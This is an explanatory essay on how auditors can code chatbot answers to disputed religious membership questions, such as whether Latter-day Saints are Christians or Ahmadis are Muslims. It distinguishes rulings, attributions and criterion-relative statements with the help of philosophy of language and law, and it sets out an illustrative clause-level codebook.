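# How to code chatbot answers about disputed group membership: rulings, attributions and criterion-relative statements

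## Disputed membership questions and the three kinds of answer

A disputed membership question asks whether a person or group belongs to a larger group when the parties disagree about what membership requires. For example, members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whom outsiders often call Mormons, say that they are Christians, and some other Christians say that they are not. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT questions like this. Researchers who want to know how often a chatbot takes a side must first decide which answers count as taking one, and their rules can reverse a study's result.

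### Five invented answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. The replies that follow are inventions, kept short so that each shows one thing.

A ruling is a statement in which the chatbot itself asserts that a group does or does not belong. "Yes, Latter-day Saints are Christians" and "No, they are not Christians" are both rulings. A coder (a person who labels answers) doesn't need an opinion about which is correct, because the label records only that the chatbot decided the matter.

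The answer "The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that its members are Christians, and some other churches deny it" is an attribution. An attribution reports the view of a named or described party on membership without endorsing it. It may misreport a church's position or leave out an important party, which would make it a bad answer but not a ruling.

A chatbot makes a criterion-relative statement when it says what follows from a named criterion for membership without asserting that the criterion is right. An example is "If a Christian is someone who accepts the Nicene Creed, then Latter-day Saints are not Christians." The Nicene Creed is a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. Under a different criterion, such as following Jesus Christ as the Son of God, Latter-day Saints would be Christians. A chatbot could give both conditionals in one answer without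 contradicting itself.

A hybrid answer combines two or more of the three kinds. An example is "Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians, and some other churches disagree. Since they worship Jesus Christ, they are Christians." The first sentence is an attribution and the second is a ruling.

The reply "Faith is a personal matter, and you may want to talk to a religious leader you trust" is a non-answer because the chatbot doesn't rule on membership, attribute a view to anyone or apply a criterion.

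Real answers are messier than these, so telling the three kinds apart requires explicit tests. The messiness comes partly from chatbots' wording and partly from the disputes, which are more complicated than one side saying yes and the other saying no.

### Latter-day Saints and Christianity

Members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints "unequivocally affirm themselves to ...", according to the church's *Are “Mormons” Christian?* (2016). A question-and-answer page from the church opens with "Yes" and gives a criterion, explaining "Christian" as a follower of Jesus Christ. In a newsroom statement, the church acknowledges that it differs from other churches in doctrine, including additional scripture and living apostles and prophets, but denies that these differences disqualify its members as Christians.

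People who say Latter-day Saints are not Christian use other criteria. LDS365, an unofficial site, lists the usual reasons: Latter-day Saints do not accept the creeds written after the New Testament; their church does not descend from the Roman Catholic, Eastern Orthodox or Protestant churches; and their scripture includes the Book of Mormon and other texts besides the Bible. The church's supporters and critics can agree on all these facts and still disagree about the conclusion, because they may differ over whether, for example, a Christian has to accept the creeds. In a newsroom post, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints explains that for some Christians the word "Christian" refers to the narrower category of "creedal Christian".

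The Catholic Church has issued an official decision that bears on the matter, but it addresses only the narrower question of whether baptism in the Latter-day Saint church is valid. In June 2001 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, took up a *dubium*, a formal query, on that question. Its *Response to a 'Dubium' on the validity of baptism* (2001) is essentially one word, "Negative", with a note that Pope John Paul II had approved it.

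The Jesuit priest Luis Ladaria gave the reasons separately. They needed explaining because the Catholic Church had until then presumed that the baptism was valid, and had long taught that a baptizer's mistaken beliefs do not normally invalidate the sacrament. In *The Question of the Validity of Baptism*, Ladaria (2001) considers the four requirements of Catholic doctrine: the matter, the form of words, the intention of the minister and the disposition of the recipient. Latter-day Saints use water, so the matter raises no problem. Their formula also names the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, but Ladaria objects that the words mean something else to them. On his account, they believe in three gods who form one divinity, whereas Catholic doctrine holds that there are three persons in one God. He argues that a minister who believes this cannot intend what the Catholic Church intends by baptism,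 and that a recipient who has learned the same doctrine cannot have the right disposition.

Neither the congregation nor Ladaria declares that Latter-day Saints are not Christians. Ladaria writes that their rite "is not Christian Baptism", but adds that the decision concerns a particular question and is not a judgment on the church's members. Concluding from the invalid baptism that they are not Christians requires another premise, such as that only a validly baptized person is a Christian. So a chatbot that tells a user "the Catholic Church says Latter-day Saints are not Christians" attributes more to the church than these documents contain. A chatbot that says only that the Catholic Church does not recognize their baptism represents the documents accurately but, strictly speaking, does not report a view about membership. Whoever writes the coding rules has to decide whether to count that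 statement as an attribution anyway.

### Ahmadis and Islam

Ahmadis are followers of Mirza Ghulam Ahmad of Qadian, whom they hold to be the Messiah. *What is Ahmadiyyat?*, a book on Al Islam, the community's official website, states flatly that they too belong to the religion they claim, saying that Ahmadis are Muslims. The opposing position has the force of a national constitution, which critics of the Latter-day Saints lack.

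Pakistan's parliament added a test for who is not a Muslim to the constitution through the *Constitution Second Amendment Act 1974* (1974). Under the test, a person is "not a Muslim for the purposes of the Constitution or law" if he or she does not believe in the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, claims to be a prophet after him, or recognizes such a claimant as a prophet or religious reformer. That clause named no group, although another clause of the act mentioned the "Quadiani group" and the "Lahori group", the two branches of the Ahmadiyya movement. In March 1985 a presidential order replaced the test with two definitions, which still stand in Article 260(3) of *The Constitution of Pakistan*. One defines "Muslim" by much the same beliefs. The other defines "non-Muslim" and lists Ahmadis of both branches by name, along with Christians, Hindus, Sikhs, Buddhists, Parsis and Bahais.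 The definitions apply to the constitution and to "all enactments and other legal instruments", unless the subject or context requires otherwise.

The classification has legal consequences for Ahmadis. The Express Tribune's *Legitimate discrimination* explains that sections 298-B and 298-C of Pakistan's penal code forbid them to call their place of worship a *masjid*, the ordinary word for a mosque. *SC defines Qadianis constitutional status* (Abbasi, 2024) reports an October 2024 ruling by Pakistan's Supreme Court that Ahmadis must accept the status the constitution gives them.

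Ahmadis reject the classification on two distinct grounds, one of which is authority. In *Are Ahmadis Muslim or Non-Muslim?*, Iqbal, an Ahmadi missionary in Canada, replies to young Pakistanis who had declared on social media that Ahmadis are non-Muslims, citing the consensus of the Muslim community as one of their reasons. Iqbal answers that neither a parliament nor a social media user can settle who is a Muslim, because that authority rests with God or with someone to whom God reveals it. He then goes through tests that he takes from the Quran and the sayings of Muhammad, such as whether Ahmadis call themselves Muslims and whether they recite the *kalima*, the declaration that there is no god but Allah and that Muhammad is his messenger.

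The other ground is that Ahmadis say they pass their opponents' test. Al Islam says the allegation that they deny the finality of Muhammad's prophethood is false. Both sides therefore affirm the doctrine in words but disagree about what it means and who meets it. Similarly, Catholics and Latter-day Saints both baptize in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit.

The third kind of answer, a criterion-relative statement, can take a side even when it looks neutral. "If a Muslim must believe in the finality of Muhammad's prophethood, Ahmadis are not Muslims" assumes that Ahmadis don't meet the criterion, which they dispute. They accept the criterion but reject the conclusion. "Under Article 260(3) of Pakistan's constitution, Ahmadis are non-Muslims" is safer. Ahmadis deny that the article has any religious authority, but it names them, so applying it doesn't require interpreting a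 doctrine.

### Audits, codebooks and units

In an audit, researchers put the same set of questions to different chatbots, measure features of the answers and compare the chatbots. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes a recent example by CEFE-AI, a group with researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. The group evaluated 27 language models, the systems that underlie chatbots, with 150 questions on subjects such as grief, marriage, addiction and meaning. Among other things, it wanted to know whether religion came up in the answers at all, but it was not studying membership disputes.

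Before researchers can report a number from such a study, a coder has to read each answer and give it a label from a fixed list. This step is called coding. The codebook defines the labels and gives the rules for hard cases. OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* reports one of the CEFE-AI group's rules, which was that even a single mention of religion counted. This lenient rule strengthens the group's finding that the models brought up religion less than people expected, because a stricter rule, such as one requiring a full sentence of religious content, could only have lowered the models' scores.

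Coders also need to know the unit of coding, which is the stretch of text that receives one label. It may be a clause, a sentence or the whole answer. The invented hybrid, for example, has one sentence on who disagrees and another concluding that Latter-day Saints are Christians. If the unit is the sentence, the coder records one attribution and one ruling. If the unit is the whole answer, the coder has to pick a single label. Under one codebook, coders might label the answer a ruling because it ends in one, while under another they might use a separate label for hybrids. The same answer would then raise the ruling rate, which is the share of a chatbot's answers that coders label as rulings, under the first codebook but not the second.

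### Reliability and validity

Researchers judge a codebook by its reliability and validity, which people easily confuse. Reliability is the degree to which coders who label the same answers separately choose the same labels. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture.

A codebook rule can be reliable and still produce wrong labels. Suppose a rule labels an answer a ruling if it contains the words "are Christians". Two coders would rarely disagree, since a text search could apply the rule. But it would wrongly include "Latter-day Saints say that they are Christians", which is an attribution, and miss "Yes, they belong to the Christian family", which is a ruling. A rule that labels an answer a ruling if the chatbot takes a side is much closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it is less reliable because each coder has to decide what counts as taking a side. Two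 careful coders may well disagree about an answer that gives one church four sentences and its critics half a sentence.

High agreement is therefore necessary but not enough, because coders who share a misunderstanding can agree perfectly. The single-mention rule for religion has the same limit. Coders can probably apply it easily, and it is a fair measure of whether religion appears in an answer. It would be a poor measure of whether the answer treats religion well, and even perfect agreement would not make that reading of the score valid.

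### How many people ask

OpenAI published an analysis of religious use of ChatGPT on October 8, 2026. According to RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week*, the company counted more than 70 million religion-related requests a week from September 2025 to September 2026. About 22 million of these concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern practices and holidays, and another 16 million concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The shares in the title of Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* work out to roughly 31 million requests a week about Islam and 24 million about Christianity.

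None of these categories isolates disputed membership questions, which may be a very small part of the total. But if one in ten thousand of the 70 million weekly requests raised such a question, ChatGPT would answer about 7,000 of them a week. If it habitually ruled one way, its rulings would reach far more people than those of any single cleric who ruled the same way from a pulpit.

OpenAI has also written that AI "is not - and should not become - an arbiter of religious truth" and that this role belongs to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations", in a passage quoted at length in Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. The statement implies that a chatbot should not issue its own ruling on a disputed membership question, but it leaves open whose view the chatbot should report, because those are the parties who disagree.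 An audit that codes rulings properly can check whether ChatGPT avoids issuing them.

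## What separates a ruling from a report and from a conditional claim

A chatbot can say "Latter-day Saints are Christians", "Latter-day Saints say that they are Christians" or "By the standard of following Jesus Christ, Latter-day Saints are Christians". These sentences differ in what would make them true and in what they commit the chatbot to, though a user reading quickly could take all three as a yes. A coder can usually tell the three kinds apart by checking for those two differences.

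### Three logical forms

Let *g* be a group, *M* the larger group it may belong to, *a* a party with a view on the matter and *c* a criterion for membership. A ruling has the form "*g* belongs to *M*", an attribution has the form "*a* holds that *g* belongs to *M*", and a criterion-relative statement has the form "by criterion *c*, *g* belongs to *M*". Each form also has a negative version.

Whether an attribution is true depends only on what *a* holds. "The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints holds that its members are Christians" is true because the church has said so in print, and it would still be true if the church were wrong. One could check it by looking at official statements, sermons or surveys of believers.

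The truth of a criterion-relative statement depends on what the criterion requires and what the group is like, not on whether anyone accepts the criterion. For example, "Almost nobody alive is a Christian by the criterion of having been baptized in the River Jordan" is true, although no church uses that criterion.

A ruling is true if the group meets whatever membership really requires, and the parties disagree about what that is. Some people think God or scripture has fixed the requirement. Others think no requirement is correct in itself, and that "Latter-day Saints are Christians" is therefore incomplete until someone supplies a criterion. A coder doesn't have to decide between these views, because the speaker has asserted membership without qualification either way.

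A report, a conditional claim and a ruling about the same group can differ in how well supported they are. The report "The Catholic Church holds that Latter-day Saints are not Christians" goes beyond the Vatican's 2001 documents on baptism. The conditional claim "If nobody is a Christian without a baptism that the Catholic Church accepts, people baptized only as Latter-day Saints are not Christians" is true, because those documents reject Latter-day Saint baptism. The ruling "Latter-day Saints are not Christians" remains in dispute.

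A criterion-relative statement implies a ruling only if we add the premise that the criterion is correct, and an attribution implies one only if we add that the party is right. A chatbot can add such a premise by writing "since" instead of "if". "Since a Christian must accept the Nicene Creed, Latter-day Saints are not Christians" is a ruling, while the same sentence with "if" is a conditional. A chatbot can also state the premise in a separate sentence, as in "A Christian is anyone who follows Jesus Christ. Latter-day Saints follow Jesus Christ." Neither sentence has the form of a ruling, but together they entail one.

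### Findings, decisions and reports

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. He called an utterance a verdictive if it delivers a finding "upon evidence or reasons", as a jury, an arbitrator or an umpire does. The finding can concern fact or value, and it need not be official or final. An estimate counts, and so does an opinion of someone's character, such as "I should call him industrious".

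Rulings fit this description well. A chatbot holds no office, but it doesn't need one to deliver a finding. "Christian" and "Muslim" can describe a person and, among believers, also praise them.

Austin contrasted verdictives with exercitives, in which a speaker uses a power or exerts influence. An exercitive is "a decision that something is to be so", and his examples include appointing, sentencing and excommunicating. Pakistan's authorities changed Ahmadis' legal status by writing them into the constitution as non-Muslims. A chatbot that says "Ahmadis are not Muslims" makes a claim that can be right or wrong, but it changes nobody's status. Official speakers often give a verdict and exercise a power at once. An umpire's call makes a batsman out, but Austin points out that it also purports to be correct.

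Attributions are what J. L. Austin called expositives, which speakers use to set out views and conduct arguments. His examples include "report", "state" and "describe".

Austin's classes are less help with criterion-relative statements, because applying a criterion also produces a finding. His list of verdictives includes "calculate", "interpret as" and "hold (as a matter of law)". A chatbot that says Ahmadis fail a test of belief has made a finding about what Ahmadi doctrine means, even if it leaves open whether the test is the right one. Rulings and criterion-relative statements can both be verdictives, so the coder needs another way to distinguish them.

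Austin also drew a finer distinction, between "I call you out" and "I call that 'out'". In the first, the speaker takes the meaning of "out" for granted and gives a verdict on the player, while in the second he gives a verdict on how to use the word. Similarly, someone who says "Latter-day Saints are Christians" may be applying a meaning of "Christian" that he takes to be settled, or he may be urging a meaning on the listener.

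### Accepting a rule and describing it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart addresses a similar problem in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, by looking at how people talk about law. On his account, a legal system rests on a rule of recognition, which officials and others use to identify which rules count as law. Someone who accepts that rule says "It is the law that...", which Hart calls an internal statement. An observer who does not accept it can still make an external statement, for example that "in England they recognize as law" whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts.

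A ruling resembles an internal statement, so a chatbot can rule without mentioning any criterion. An umpire who calls "Out" applies the rules of cricket without reciting them. Likewise, a chatbot that answers "Yes, they are Christians" applies some standard of membership without stating it.

Attributions resemble external statements, though less closely. Hart's observer reports which rule people accept, but most attributions report only the conclusion people reach. "Some churches count people as Christians only if they accept the creeds" is closer to Hart's example than "Some churches say that Latter-day Saints are not Christians". It is also more useful to someone who wants to know why the churches disagree.

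The comparison with rulings fails because the speakers can't take the same things for granted. A person who makes an internal statement normally presupposes that the rule of recognition is in general use. In Hart's example, an Oxfordshire County Council by-law is valid because a minister's order authorized it, the order because a statute authorized it, and the statute because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. Questions about validity stop at the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. That rule is neither valid nor invalid, and people in the system simply accept it.

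In a disputed membership question, people can trace their reasons back in the same way and end at different final rules. One person stops at the historic creeds, and another at the New Testament or a living prophet. A chatbot that rules on the question therefore gives a verdict when the two sides share no rule for deciding it.

Criterion-relative statements are neither internal nor external, but Hart describes speakers who come close to making them. A teacher of Roman law may talk as if the system were still in force and solve problems in its terms. A White Russian émigré may claim property under a Tsarist rule of inheritance. If both say "The estate passes to the eldest son", only the émigré means it as a claim about who owns the estate.

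Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, called statements like the teacher's detached. *Detached Statements* (McBride 2017) begins its analysis with Raz's standard example. An Orthodox Jew who knows little of his religion's law asks a Catholic friend, an expert in that law, what he should do. Both know that the friend does not regard Jewish law as binding. The friend answers by working out what the law requires, not by reporting the opinions of rabbis, and he could be right about it where a rabbi was wrong.

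This is the best philosophical match for a criterion-relative statement, with one important difference. Raz's expert can say "You should do this", without an "if" or an "according to", because his friend already knows which point of view he is speaking from. A chatbot can rely on that understanding only if the question specifies the point of view. The answer "No" is criterion-relative when a user asks "Under Pakistan's constitution, are Ahmadis Muslims?" but a ruling when the user asks only "Are Ahmadis Muslims?", so coders have to read the question along with the answer.

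Phrases such as "from a Catholic point of view" can introduce either an attribution or a criterion-relative statement. "From a Catholic point of view, Latter-day Saints are not Christians" might mean that the Catholic Church says so, or that it follows from Catholic doctrine, whether or not the church has ever drawn that conclusion.

### A test of commitment

Only a ruling commits the speaker to a conclusion about membership. A coder can test for this by adding "but they are mistaken" or "but that is the wrong criterion" to the sentence. If the result does not contradict itself, the sentence is not a ruling.

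| Sentence | Added words | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Latter-day Saints are Christians." | "But anyone who says so is mistaken." | Contradiction | Ruling |
| "The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that its members are Christians." | "But it is mistaken." | Coherent | Attribution |
| "If a Christian must accept the Nicene Creed, Latter-day Saints are not Christians." | "But that is the wrong criterion." | Coherent | Criterion-relative statement |
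| "Muslim scholars recognize that Ahmadis are not Muslims." | "But they are mistaken." | Contradiction | Ruling |

The sentence about Muslim scholars is a ruling, even though it names a party and reports what that party thinks. Its verb is "recognize", and people can only recognize *that* something is so if it is so. Linguists call such verbs factive, and "know" and "realize" are other examples. With "say" in place of "recognize", the sentence would be an attribution. Coders need the test to tell these two versions apart, because both name a party.

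The same verb can appear in a ruling or in a report. "Pakistan does not recognize Ahmadis *as* Muslims, but it is mistaken" is coherent, because to recognize someone as something is to grant a status, which one can grant or withhold wrongly. A codebook that listed "recognize" as a ruling word would wrongly code that sentence as a ruling.

The test also helps when a speaker only hints at the criterion. "In the broad sense, Latter-day Saints are Christians" doesn't define the broad sense. But a speaker could add that the broad sense is the wrong one, so the sentence is criterion-relative, though not very informative.

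The coder asks what anyone who asserted the sentence would be committed to, which requires no theory of whether a chatbot has beliefs. Austin held that giving a verdict commits the speaker at least to consistency, so auditors can check whether a chatbot's verdicts are consistent. A chatbot contradicts itself if it tells one user that Ahmadis are Muslims and another that they are not. It can cite an Ahmadi source to the first user and the Pakistani constitution to the second without contradicting itself, though an auditor may well want to know why it did so.

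The test misses part of what a speaker claims when the parties share a criterion but disagree about who meets it. Ahmadis and their opponents, for example, agree that a Muslim must believe in the finality of Muhammad's prophethood but disagree about whether Ahmadis believe in it. A speaker who says "If a Muslim must believe in that finality, Ahmadis are not Muslims" can coherently add "but that is the wrong criterion", so the sentence counts as criterion-relative. Yet the sentence still implies that Ahmadis don't believe in the finality, which a coder can show by adding "but they do believe in it" and getting a contradiction. A codebook that uses the test needs a rule for labelling such sentences.

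### Whether any answer is neutral

A critic could accept the test and still deny that it finds the chatbots that take sides. Consider two invented answers:

- "Latter-day Saints claim to be Christians, but the historic churches recognize as Christians only those who accept the creeds."
- "Latter-day Saints describe themselves as Christians and say that they follow Jesus Christ, though some churches dispute the label."

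Both consist of attributions, and neither commits the chatbot to a conclusion, but they favor opposite sides. The first puts the critics last and calls them "historic", and it pairs "claim", which suggests doubt, with "recognize", which sounds official. The second gives the Latter-day Saints a reason for their view and their critics none. Criterion-relative statements can be slanted in the same way, since a chatbot that mentions only the Nicene Creed will produce a "no" and one that mentions only following Jesus will produce a "yes". According to this objection, avoiding rulings only makes the side-taking harder to see. Austin would have had some sympathy with it, since he wrote that descriptions are selective, that people utter them for a purpose, and that what a statement leaves out affects whether it is true.

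W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives a reason to think the problem goes deeper than word choice. He argued that some concepts inevitably produce endless disputes about their proper use. These disputes are genuine and the parties have respectable arguments, but no argument can end them. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points system or official judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. Each team bowls in its own style, concentrating on speed, direction or swerve, for example, and its supporters call it the champions. The others may admit that the team with the largest and loudest following is the "effective champions" without conceding that it plays best. They are all still playing the same game, because every team modeled its play on the same original team but valued different things in it.

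Gallie applied this to art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion, and he thought religion fitted best. His example was the phrase "a Christian life". People use it to praise a complex achievement, but they rank the parts of that achievement differently and use the phrase against one another. Disputed membership questions look similar. Latter-day Saints and their critics both appeal to Jesus but disagree about what following him requires, as Ahmadis and their opponents do with Muhammad.

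If Gallie is right, a chatbot can't give a neutral answer by reporting the majority view. The majority view only shows which side is currently winning, and a user may think it settles the dispute. Gallie also doubted that people can stay out of such disputes for long, since they often have to take sides on the principle that "he who is not for us is against us".

Gallie's argument doesn't fully apply to chatbots. The person he says can't stay uncommitted is a wavering supporter who has to back one team or another. Someone who only describes the game to a visitor is in a different position. The word "Christian" also may not always imply praise, as it does in "a Christian life"; on a census form, it may be neutral. Gallie himself lists three things that people may chiefly mean by democracy: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and continuous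 participation by citizens. That list is only a description, but he makes a finding of his own when he calls the common Western claim that the first is an absolute requirement "confused".

The dispute may also be about the word itself. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes metalinguistic negotiation, in which people argue about how to use a word by using it. For example, Oscar and Callie are cooking together and have both tasted the chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and what each says is true by their own threshold for "spicy". They disagree about where the threshold should be, which matters because cooks who have agreed to call a dish spicy tend to stop adding spice. Plunkett and Sundell give much the same treatment to an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat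 was an athlete, where both speakers know how fast he ran and what he won.

People arguing over whether Latter-day Saints are Christians may likewise agree on the facts about the church and disagree only about how to use "Christian". A chatbot that rules on the question would then be pressing one usage on the user. A chatbot that offers a single criterion would be doing something similar but milder, by presenting that criterion as the natural one to consider.

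Plunkett and Sundell present this analysis as a strong candidate, not as an account of every dispute over an evaluative word, and many believers would reject it for religious membership. The Ahmadi missionary Iqbal, who leaves the question of who is a Muslim to God, does not think that he is negotiating over a word. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast agrees that some disputes about values are metalinguistic, but he argues that Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on its existing social role. This general objection fits Iqbal's case, since a believer would say that the label "Muslim" deserves its importance because of what is true about the people who bear it. So a chatbot that told users "this is really a dispute about the word" would be taking a position that some of the parties reject.

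### Commitment and slant

The best reply to the objection is that commitment and slant are separate properties. Commitment is whether the chatbot asserts a conclusion about membership. Slant is whether the way it presents the parties or criteria favors one side. A chatbot might give both sides' best reasons in equal detail and then rule, or quote only the critics and never rule. If coders record the two properties separately, instead of using one label such as "takes a side", auditors can report that a chatbot seldom rules but usually puts the critics first.

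The reply also shows that the part of the objection about order is weaker than it seems. Any single answer has to mention one party before another, but a chatbot gives thousands of answers. If it put Latter-day Saints first in half of them and their critics first in the other half, its ordering would favor neither side. Auditors can therefore measure this kind of slant across many answers, even when they could not fairly accuse any single answer of it. Gallie offers a reason to value attributions despite their imperfections. He thought that people who recognize rival uses of a contested concept gain a lasting source of criticism of their own use, and that their arguments would improve as a result.

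The reply is weaker where slant is hard to tell apart from commitment. "Says", "claims", "alleges" and "falsely claims" express roughly increasing disapproval. Under the commitment test, only "falsely claims" commits the speaker, because the speaker can't then add "and they are right" without self-contradiction. The test treats "alleges" the same as "says", but many readers wouldn't, so a coder who followed it could record no commitment in an answer that most users understood as a "no".

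Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree over a claim that one of them only implies. Suppose someone says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and someone else replies that there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first implies that there is exactly one. If the same goes for chatbots, an answer that implies that Latter-day Saints are not Christians takes a side in the dispute, even if it doesn't literally say so. A chatbot with a low ruling rate could then still take sides often, and a company that trained its chatbot only to avoid rulings might teach it to imply them.

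Coders could also record what an answer implies, but they would need a baseline to judge slant, which they don't need to judge commitment. The baseline could be equal space for each side, or space in proportion to the number of adherents, which would give Ahmadis very little. It could also give priority to a group's own account of itself, which would suit the Latter-day Saints and Ahmadis better than their critics. Choosing any of these baselines means taking a view on whose opinion counts, which is often part of the dispute. Two coders who disagree about whether Ahmadis are Muslims can still agree that a sentence asserts that they are, but they may find it much harder to agree on whether an answer treated each side fairly.

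## Rules for coding answers that attribute views and then conclude

A chatbot might report what Latter-day Saints and their critics say, and then add that Latter-day Saints are Christians. Two coders who use the commitment test can label every sentence the same way and still disagree about whether the whole answer is a ruling, because it contains one, or an attribution, because most of it is a report. The test classifies single statements, so a codebook also needs rules for classifying whole answers.

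The codebook below is the author's own illustration. Nobody has tried it on real answers, and coders who did would surely find cases it doesn't cover.

### Splitting the answer into clauses

The coder first splits the answer into clauses, because one sentence can report a view and then overrule it, as in "Some churches disagree, but Latter-day Saints are Christians." But the coder keeps a reporting phrase with the view it reports, an "if" clause with its consequence, and a "since" or "because" clause with the conclusion it supports. For example, cutting "The church teaches that its members are Christians" after "that" would make the rest look like a ruling.

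For each clause, the coder fills in three fields:

- Commitment: who is committed to a claim about membership (the chatbot, a party or nobody)
- Criterion: the criterion for membership that the clause names, if any
- Direction: belongs, does not belong or open

A clause that makes no claim about membership stays blank. The fields determine the label for every other clause. If the chatbot is committed to "belongs" or "does not belong", the clause is a ruling, even if it also names a criterion. If only a party is committed, the clause is an attribution. If nobody is committed but the clause states what follows from a criterion, it is a criterion-relative statement.

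The commitment field has a precedent in computational linguistics, where researchers have long marked up news stories to show who vouches for what. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) gives the example of a writer who reports what a company said. The writer is committed only to the company having said it, while the company is committed to its being true. FactBank, a collection of newspaper texts described in *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017), also records the two commitments separately. For "Peter affirmed P", it marks P as certain for Peter and the writer as uncommitted.

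A single clause can have several sources, so *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) allows more than one per sentence. Coders of chatbot answers should also allow this, because the chatbot may be one of the sources. For example, "Like most scholars, I would call them Christians" attributes the view to both the scholars and the chatbot, so it is a ruling.

The other complication is negation. *eRST* (2024), a scheme for marking how the parts of a text relate, separates positive attributions from negative ones such as "officials did not say". "The Catholic Church has not declared that Latter-day Saints are not Christians" is a negative attribution. The right entry is "open" rather than "does not belong", because the sentence reports that the church has not taken that position.

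"Open" can also be the chatbot's own view, as in "I think this is a genuine toss-up." Joan Timoneda, a political scientist, would count that as taking a position. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), he put questions on abortion, climate change and other subjects to six AI systems and had two language models label the answers. He instructed them to judge answers that cover both sides by "ownership": a chatbot has taken a position if it presents balance as its own assessment, but not if it attributes every view to others.

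That makes sense for abortion, where a middle position is a real policy. There is less room for a middle position on membership, and "it's a toss-up" doesn't state that anyone belongs or doesn't, so this codebook does not count it as a ruling. The entry "chatbot, open" stays in the record so that an auditor who prefers Timoneda's rule can find it.

### A worked example

The following answer to "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" is an invention of 78 words:

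> The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that its members are Christians. Many evangelical Protestants say they are not, because the church rejects the historic creeds, and the Catholic Church does not recognize Latter-day Saint baptism. The disagreement goes back to the nineteenth century. Latter-day Saints are Christians, since they worship Jesus Christ as the Son of God. If only people who accept the Nicene Creed count as Christians, however, Latter-day Saints do not qualify.

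The coder splits it into six clauses and records them as follows.

| Clause | Commitment | Criterion | Direction | Label | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Church ... teaches that its members are Christians | The church | None | Belongs | Attribution | 14 |
| Many evangelical Protestants say that they are not, because ... | Many evangelical Protestants | Accepting the creeds | Does not belong | Attribution | 15 |
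| and the Catholic Church does not recognize their baptism | Blank | Blank | Blank | None | 9 |
| The disagreement goes back to the nineteenth century | Blank | Blank | Blank | None | 8 |
| Since they worship Jesus Christ ..., Latter-day Saints are Christians | The chatbot | Worshipping Jesus as the Son of God | Belongs | Ruling | 14 |
| If only people who accept the Nicene Creed count ... | Nobody | Accepting the Nicene Creed | Does not belong | Criterion-relative statement | 18 |

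Only the clause on baptism is debatable. It stays blank because the Catholic Church's decision was about a sacrament, not about who is a Christian.

### Four rules for the whole answer

The coder now has four labeled clauses of three kinds. They can be combined into a result for the whole answer in at least four reasonable ways, and each gives a different result here.

| Rule | Result for the invented answer | Research question |
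|---|---|---|
| The last commitment decides | Criterion-relative statement | Where does the answer leave the user? |
| Any ruling anywhere decides | Ruling | Does the chatbot ever decide the matter itself? |
| The larger part of the text decides | Attribution | What does the answer mostly consist of? |
| All labels are kept as a set | Attribution, ruling and criterion-relative statement | Which kinds of statement does the chatbot combine? |

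Under the last-commitment rule, the answer takes the label of the last clause that points to "belongs" or "does not belong", even if only conditionally. The rule suits a study of what users take away from answers if they remember endings best, which the researchers would have to check. In the example, the rule changes the label and also reverses the direction to "does not belong", although the chatbot's only ruling was that Latter-day Saints are Christians. The rule also works badly for chatbots that answer first and qualify later, because it would code "Yes, they are Christians, though some churches say they aren't" as an attribution.

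The any-ruling rule sorts answers by whether they contain a ruling. It is the right rule for checking a chatbot against OpenAI's statement that AI should not be an arbiter of religious truth, since a single ruling conflicts with that statement. But it gives the same label to a bare "Yes" and a 300-word survey with one careless ruling. Longer answers also have more clauses that could contain a ruling, so a wordy chatbot may be coded as ruling more often than a terse one only because it writes more.

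Under the larger-part rule, the coder counts the words of each kind and labels the answer by the kind with the most. The example has 29 words of attribution, 18 of criterion-relative statement and 14 of ruling. This is useful for finding out what information chatbots provide, but it measures side-taking poorly, because a ruling takes very few words. A chatbot could describe the parties for 200 words, finish with "So no, they are not Christians", and not be coded as ruling.

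Keeping all the labels as a set loses the least information of the four rules. But three kinds of statement make seven possible sets, and non-answers add an eighth category, so in a small audit some categories may contain only one or two answers. A set also doesn't show whether the chatbot ruled first or qualified first.

An auditor who keeps the clause records doesn't have to choose between the rules in advance, since they can calculate all four results from the records. If the study has to report one ruling rate, the any-ruling rule fits best, because the other single-label rules can give a different label to an answer that plainly contains a ruling. The auditor should still say which rule produced the figure.

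### Boundary cases

"Most Christians say no" is an attribution to a party that the chatbot describes but doesn't name. It reports the majority's view without ruling on the question, so a speaker can add "but they are mistaken" without contradiction. Timoneda's instructions have a separate label for answers that present a position as the "reasonable/mainstream view". Those answers are different because calling a view "reasonable" or "mainstream" also recommends it.

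Timoneda's scale for answers about Nazism makes a similar distinction. "Most people consider it evil" gets 6 or 7 out of 10 for strength of condemnation, while a clear condemnation in the chatbot's own voice gets at least 8. If "Most Christians say no" is the whole answer, many users will take this as a "no", and an auditor who measures slant should record that it gives only one side. The coder should leave it to surveys to establish whether most Christians do say no.

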